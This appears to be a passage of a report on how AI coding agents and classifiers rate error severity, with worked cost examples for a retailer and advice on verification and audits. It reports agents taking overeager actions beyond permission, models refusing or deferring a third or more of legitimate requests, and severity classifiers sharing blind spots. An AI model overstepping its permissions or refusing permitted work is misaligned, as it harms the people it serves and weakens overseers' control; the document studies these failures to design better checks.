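This reaches €6.25 when *q* is 6.05 divided by 4,999.80, or about 0.12%. The retailer should therefore stop repairing these errors automatically if more than about one in 830 minor labels is wrong, even though each correctly labelled error carries a risk of only 20 cents when repaired.

The limit depends almost entirely on how bad a hidden error can be:

| Loss if a wrongly labelled repair fails | Wrong labels the retailer can accept |
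|---|---|
| €5,000 | 1 in 8 |
| €50,000 | 1 in 83 |
| €500,000 | 1 in 830 |

The calculation assumes that repairs fail equally often whether or not the error was labelled correctly. That is probably too optimistic, because someone who misjudges an error may also misunderstand how to repair it. If one in ten repairs of mislabelled errors failed, the limit in the last row would be about 1 in 8,300.

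A judge's miss rate is the share of severe errors it rates minor. The share of its minor labels that are wrong also depends on how common severe errors are. If they are rare, even a mediocre judge produces few wrong minor labels. Suppose one error in 100 is severe and the judge labels all the minor ones correctly. The retailer can then accept a miss rate of up to 12%. If one error in 20 is severe, the limit falls to 2.3%. For comparison, auto mode's first version missed 17% of overeager actions, though those were mostly misjudgments of permission.

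None of the studies above measures how often coding agents' minor labels are wrong, so an organisation has to find this out for itself.

### Rating uncertain errors higher

The simplest remedy is to choose the higher severity class when in doubt. If the retailer doubts all its minor labels, it could have the agent ask a human about every repair. Suppose two labels in 1,000 are wrong, both among the 100 repairs that touch live data. Each question costs €5, as before.

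| Policy for 1,000 repairs labelled minor | Questions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | €10,200 |
| Always ask, and the human catches 80% of bad repairs | 1,000 | €7,040 |
| Always ask, and the human catches 30% | 1,000 | €12,140 |
| Ask only about live data, and the human catches 80% | 100 | €2,680 |

Asking about everything helps if the human stays attentive, but it costs more than never asking if 1,000 questions wear the human down. Asking only about live data is by far the cheapest policy in this example, but it works that well only because both wrong labels are in that group. If one were elsewhere, the cost would rise to about €6,680.

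Over-classification causes other problems too. Zhao and Lin found that the two GPT 6.2 models rarely opened protected records too early, but they refused or put off 32% and 45% of the requests they should have carried out. And if most errors end up in the high classes, people can no longer use the labels to decide what to fix first, so a dangerous flaw could wait behind dozens that were rated too high.

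An "unknown" label can be better than a guess, because a rule could then send only the uncertain cases to a human. When Feng and colleagues let two Claude models mark parts of a rating as undetermined, both did so for all three reports on software libraries, where the answer depended on how other programs used the library. But if a model marked everything as undetermined, the rule would send every case to a human. The weaker model's "undetermined" marks rose from 10 to 26 when the researchers rearranged the study's four reports into a form with a field for unknowns.

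### Using a separate classifier

Having a separate model rate severity removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since that model doesn't have to finish the agent's task, but it may still make the same mistakes as the agent. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that their six models misrated many of the same flaws, and combining the models' answers improved the results only slightly. They attributed this partly to descriptions that were vague or left out important facts.

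Suppose one error in 20 is severe, so the retailer can accept missing up to 2.3% of severe errors. It has two classifiers that each miss 10% of them, and it treats an error as minor only if both rate it minor. If their mistakes were independent, the pair would miss 1%, which is within the limit. If the second classifier misses half of the severe errors that the first one misses, the pair misses 5%, more than twice the limit.

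Giving the second classifier different information is therefore likely to help more than using a different model. The classifier could receive the list of files a command would change, the name of the live server and the number of records affected. It should get these from the system, since the agent's summary may repeat the original mistake. If the scale uses a formula, a program should do the calculation, because some of the models Feng and colleagues tested chose their answers and then added up the score incorrectly.

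### Verifying the target

Many of the errors described above come from not knowing what an action will affect, which a program can often check in seconds. Before a deletion, it could follow every junction and list the real folders. Before a database change, it could check which server it is connected to and count the affected rows. If the agent expects to delete 12 test orders and the count is 48,000, the program should block the deletion regardless of its severity label.

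Zhao and Lin tested a related remedy on 12 tasks that restricted what agents could read. They added a checklist of about 60 words that named the policy and the conditions to check without revealing the answers. The checklist raised the four models' success rates from 31–86% to 97–100%. The models could evidently apply the rules once the checklist identified the relevant ones.

This test was small, though, and across all 24 tasks only one model's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Someone also had to know which checks each task needed, which the agents had failed to work out. An organisation can write such a checklist for common operations like deletions, payments and migrations, but it can't foresee every task.

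Verification can cause harm if the agent opens confidential records to find out whether it may open them. The agent should check the records' ownership, location and permissions before opening them.

### Auditing minor errors

People investigate errors labelled severe, so they have plenty of chances to correct a label that is too high. A serious error labelled minor may never get a second look, so the organisation has to deliberately check some errors with that label.

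Random sampling finds rare mistakes slowly. If one in 830 "minor" labels is wrong, a monthly audit of 50 has only about a 6% chance of finding a wrong one. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 830, the retailer would have to check about 2,500 labels and find no mistakes.

The retailer could learn more by checking most of the errors rated minor that involve live data, money or personal details, plus a small random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal dangerous categories that nobody thought to list. The retailer could also plant a few errors whose severity it already knows and see how the classifier rates them.

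The auditor should rate each error before seeing the existing label, and should have access to the system the error affected, because someone who reads only the same short description may repeat the first person's guess. Submitting some errors twice, weeks apart and in different words, also helps. If the two labels differ, the retailer knows that the label is unreliable, even without knowing which one was right.
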